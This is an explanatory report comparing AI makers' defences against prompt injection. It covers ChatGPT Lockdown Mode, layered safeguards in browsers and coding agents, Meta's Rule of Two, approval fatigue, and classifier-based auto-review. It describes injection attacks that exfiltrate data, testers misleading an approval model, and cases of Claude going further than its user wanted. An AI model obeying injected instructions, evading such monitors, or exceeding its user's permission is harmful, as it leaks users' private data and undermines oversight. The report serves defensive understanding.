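Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that gives up features in exchange for stronger protection against data theft. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) originally described it as a setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these restrictions:

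| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | None from the web, and ChatGPT may not display any in ordinary answers |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Off |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
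| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose |

When ChatGPT reads a stored copy of a page, no request leaves OpenAI's network. This limit, built into the design, blocks the kind of route that ShadowLeak used to steal data.

OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode does not keep prompt injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, so they can still make its answers wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft, since connected apps or new techniques may still let data out. It advises administrators against enabling an app's write actions unless they are confident that an attacker cannot see the results.

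Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own limits. OpenAI (2026) requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox, restricts the agent's web searches to stored pages, and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar site. Staff cannot override the settings that administrators enforce.

### Layers in assistants, browsers and coding agents

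Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes its protections for Gemini, and Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) covers the browser. Microsoft (2025) divides its safeguards into "probabilistic" and "deterministic" kinds, which largely correspond to model-level and design-level safeguards. Anthropic's main accounts of its safeguards are *Claude in Chrome is generally available* and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

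| Product | Model-level safeguards | Design-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Google's office apps | Training, filters, reminders in the prompt | Blocks outside images, removes suspicious links |
| Gemini in Chrome | Training, spotlighting, a page filter, a model that reviews actions | Limits addresses the model writes to known public ones, withholds stored passwords |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | System prompts, spotlighting, a filter called Prompt Shields | Restricts access to files, blocks certain images and links |
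| Claude in Chrome | Training, filters on web content, a classifier that reviews actions | Lets company administrators restrict it to approved sites |
| Claude Code | The same three kinds | Optional sandbox, permission rules |

Some layers combine model-level and design-level safeguards. In Chrome, a second model called the User Alignment Critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The design-level part is software that shows the critic only a description of the action, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly.

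Chrome's "origin sets" limit which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one set of sites the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for ingredients could read a recipe site and add items to a basket on a grocer's site, but not open the user's bank. The browser enforces the limits, but a model helps decide which sites are relevant. Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may read and act.

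Design-level rules are also quicker to change than models. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that controls confirmations, links and which tool calls may follow one another. Google can block a newly discovered attack by editing the engine's settings while it retrains its filters.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) works through an attack on a business agent that handles invoices. An outside tool's description changes, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, and the agent sends the tool a summary of 30 unpaid invoices. Microsoft recommends an approved list of tools, a review whenever a description changes, and rules that stop sensitive data from leaving in a tool call. It also recommends "least agency", which means limiting both what an agent can access and how much it may do without asking.

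### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test, partly inspired by Willison's lethal trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

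If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, the agent should not act on its own. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

The calendar assistant has all three properties when it prepares the schedule. It reads entries from strangers (A), has access to a private calendar (B) and sends email (C). The builder could remove A by showing the model only entries from trusted people, but the schedule would then omit genuine meetings arranged by outsiders. Removing B would make the task impossible because the calendar is private.

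That leaves C, and Meta's email example allows an assistant to write to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft. The fixed plan that sends one message to the boss therefore satisfies the rule. The invented meeting would still get through, though a user who checked the draft might notice it. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

Property C includes changing data, so the rule covers attacks such as deleting appointments, which the trifecta does not cover. But an agent with only A and C can still do damage, for example by posting an attacker's messages on public websites. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences, and as an addition to least privilege.

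### Approving without reading

Human approval falls between the two kinds of safeguard. Software can enforce the pause, but the protection then depends on a person's judgement.

Makers' products mostly ask for the user's approval before taking actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. OpenAI's Atlas browser asks before completing a purchase or sending an email, and Gemini may ask before deleting a calendar event. Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a stored password, pays for something or sends a message. Chrome recognises sensitive sites from a fixed list, but it uses models to recognise consequential actions, and the models can miss some. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

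Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether people read such requests. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, compared with the 93 percent Anthropic reported earlier. But they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, so they may pay more attention to one important decision than to a long series of small ones.

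Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

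The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so programmers might be more careful with their own projects. But the low stakes do not explain why testers became less careful as a session went on, since the stakes were low throughout.

Frequent approval requests can also lead people to switch the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

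### Asking less often

OpenAI reduces how often Codex asks users for approval with a sandbox and a second model. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and a feature called Auto-review decides whether it may act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user after three. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted users 720 times.

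Unlike the sandbox, Auto-review depends on a model's judgement. Testers at OpenAI misled it into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to provide guarantees.

Claude Code's auto mode also replaces most approvals with a classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so an attacker's text or the agent's mistaken reasoning can't influence it directly. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed about nine (17 percent). In most of these, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

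Microsoft is testing a design-level alternative based on the data labels from FIDES. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental versions for the command-line edition of GitHub Copilot and for the company's toolkit for building agents. In one example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. The agent reads Priya's message with unpublished sales figures, then drafts a reply to Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. The labels show that only Alex may read the draft, so the software stops and asks him. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the software could send the reply without asking.

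This makes requests rarer and more informative, because each one can show what Alex is about to disclose and to whom. The Copilot version does not yet cover every tool. GitHub's labels also mark everything in private code repositories as trusted, including any attacker's text a colleague has pasted in.

### How many organisations use these safeguards

No available survey reliably shows how many organisations have dedicated defences against prompt injection. TechVerda's *OpenAI Confirms Prompt Injection Is Permanent* cites a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers in which 65.3 percent of organisations had none. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The survey might also count a company as unprotected if it relied on narrow permissions instead of a dedicated product.

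Survey answers also depend on who responds. ASIS International's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65 percent of senior executives, but only 35 percent of staff, said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to prompt injection and tool misuse that leaks data.

A Cloud Security Alliance survey covered limits on agents more generally. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 53 percent of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and require human review for riskier ones. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38 percent require approval and 11 percent block the action automatically. If these answers are accurate, many companies depend on the people who approve requests to pay attention.

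Proofpoint, which sells security products, surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries in January 2026. According to TechInformed, half of the organisations with AI security controls still reported a suspected or confirmed incident. This is weak evidence of whether the controls work, because organisations with controls may also use more AI and notice more incidents.

### Makers' results and outside tests

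Makers can see attacks on real users and test their models with access that outsiders lack, but they also choose what to publish. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses, but it gives no numbers, and its claim does not cover attacks that went unnoticed. Google measures attacks on its office apps with and without each new defence, but Gavish does not give the resulting success rates.

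Anthropic publishes more figures, and the results depend on which attacks are tested. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the company's original browser test, so Anthropic replaced that test with one using stronger attacks from professional testers. Of the new attacks that reached the model, 3.8 percent succeeded without additional safeguards, and none succeeded with them.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare coding agents in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded with auto mode off, so the result is mainly evidence about the models themselves. Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

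That is a useful reduction of about 69 percent, but it is well below the 99.3 percent of artificial injection cases that Auto-review refused in OpenAI's own evaluation. The two tests used different attacks and versions, and a competitor paid for one of them. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that customers will get the level of protection a maker reports.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a study by outside researchers at the University of Washington, demonstrates an attack in ChatGPT Atlas that uses one website to steal data from another. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for this attack, provided an injection succeeded. The findings are consistent with the makers' view that they cannot rely on the model alone, but they also show gaps in the limits the makers placed on the browser.

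### Selling agents with an unsolved flaw

The secure-by-design campaign asks manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, yet these companies sell agents that they know attackers can fool. When Anthropic began testing its browser agent in August 2025, users had to approve high-risk actions by default. Willison (2025) called this the most open-eyed approach he had seen but wrote that it "still feels doomed to failure". He thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risks. The study of 1,053 testers gives that concern some support.

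Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because attackers cannot disable its limits with prompts. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against determined data thieves. Lockdown Mode is off by default, whereas under the principle of fail-safe defaults, risky connections would be off until users turned on each one as needed.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied that Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone, but that people at higher risk will find the protection worth the loss of some features. OpenAI also labels some network features "Elevated Risk" and argues that users should be able to decide whether to use them. More broadly, it argues that agents are useful and that makers can keep making attacks harder and more expensive, as they do with scams. Anthropic says its improved defences made it confident enough to offer Claude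 in Chrome to all paying customers, though its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns them that prompt injection is the biggest risk.

Security by design requires that a model tricked by an attack can do little harm. A warning label doesn't achieve that, but Lockdown Mode comes much closer, at least for data theft. The makers are right that security by design does not require a flawless product, and CISA's guide accepts that vulnerabilities will remain.

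Claude in Chrome, by contrast, works with the user's existing logins, and since August 2026 its default has been to act without asking the user when its classifier classifies an action as safe. This may well be safer than relying on someone who approves everything, but the safeguards Anthropic describes (training, filters and the classifier) are all model-level. In the same month, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advised companies never to make such checks the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically.
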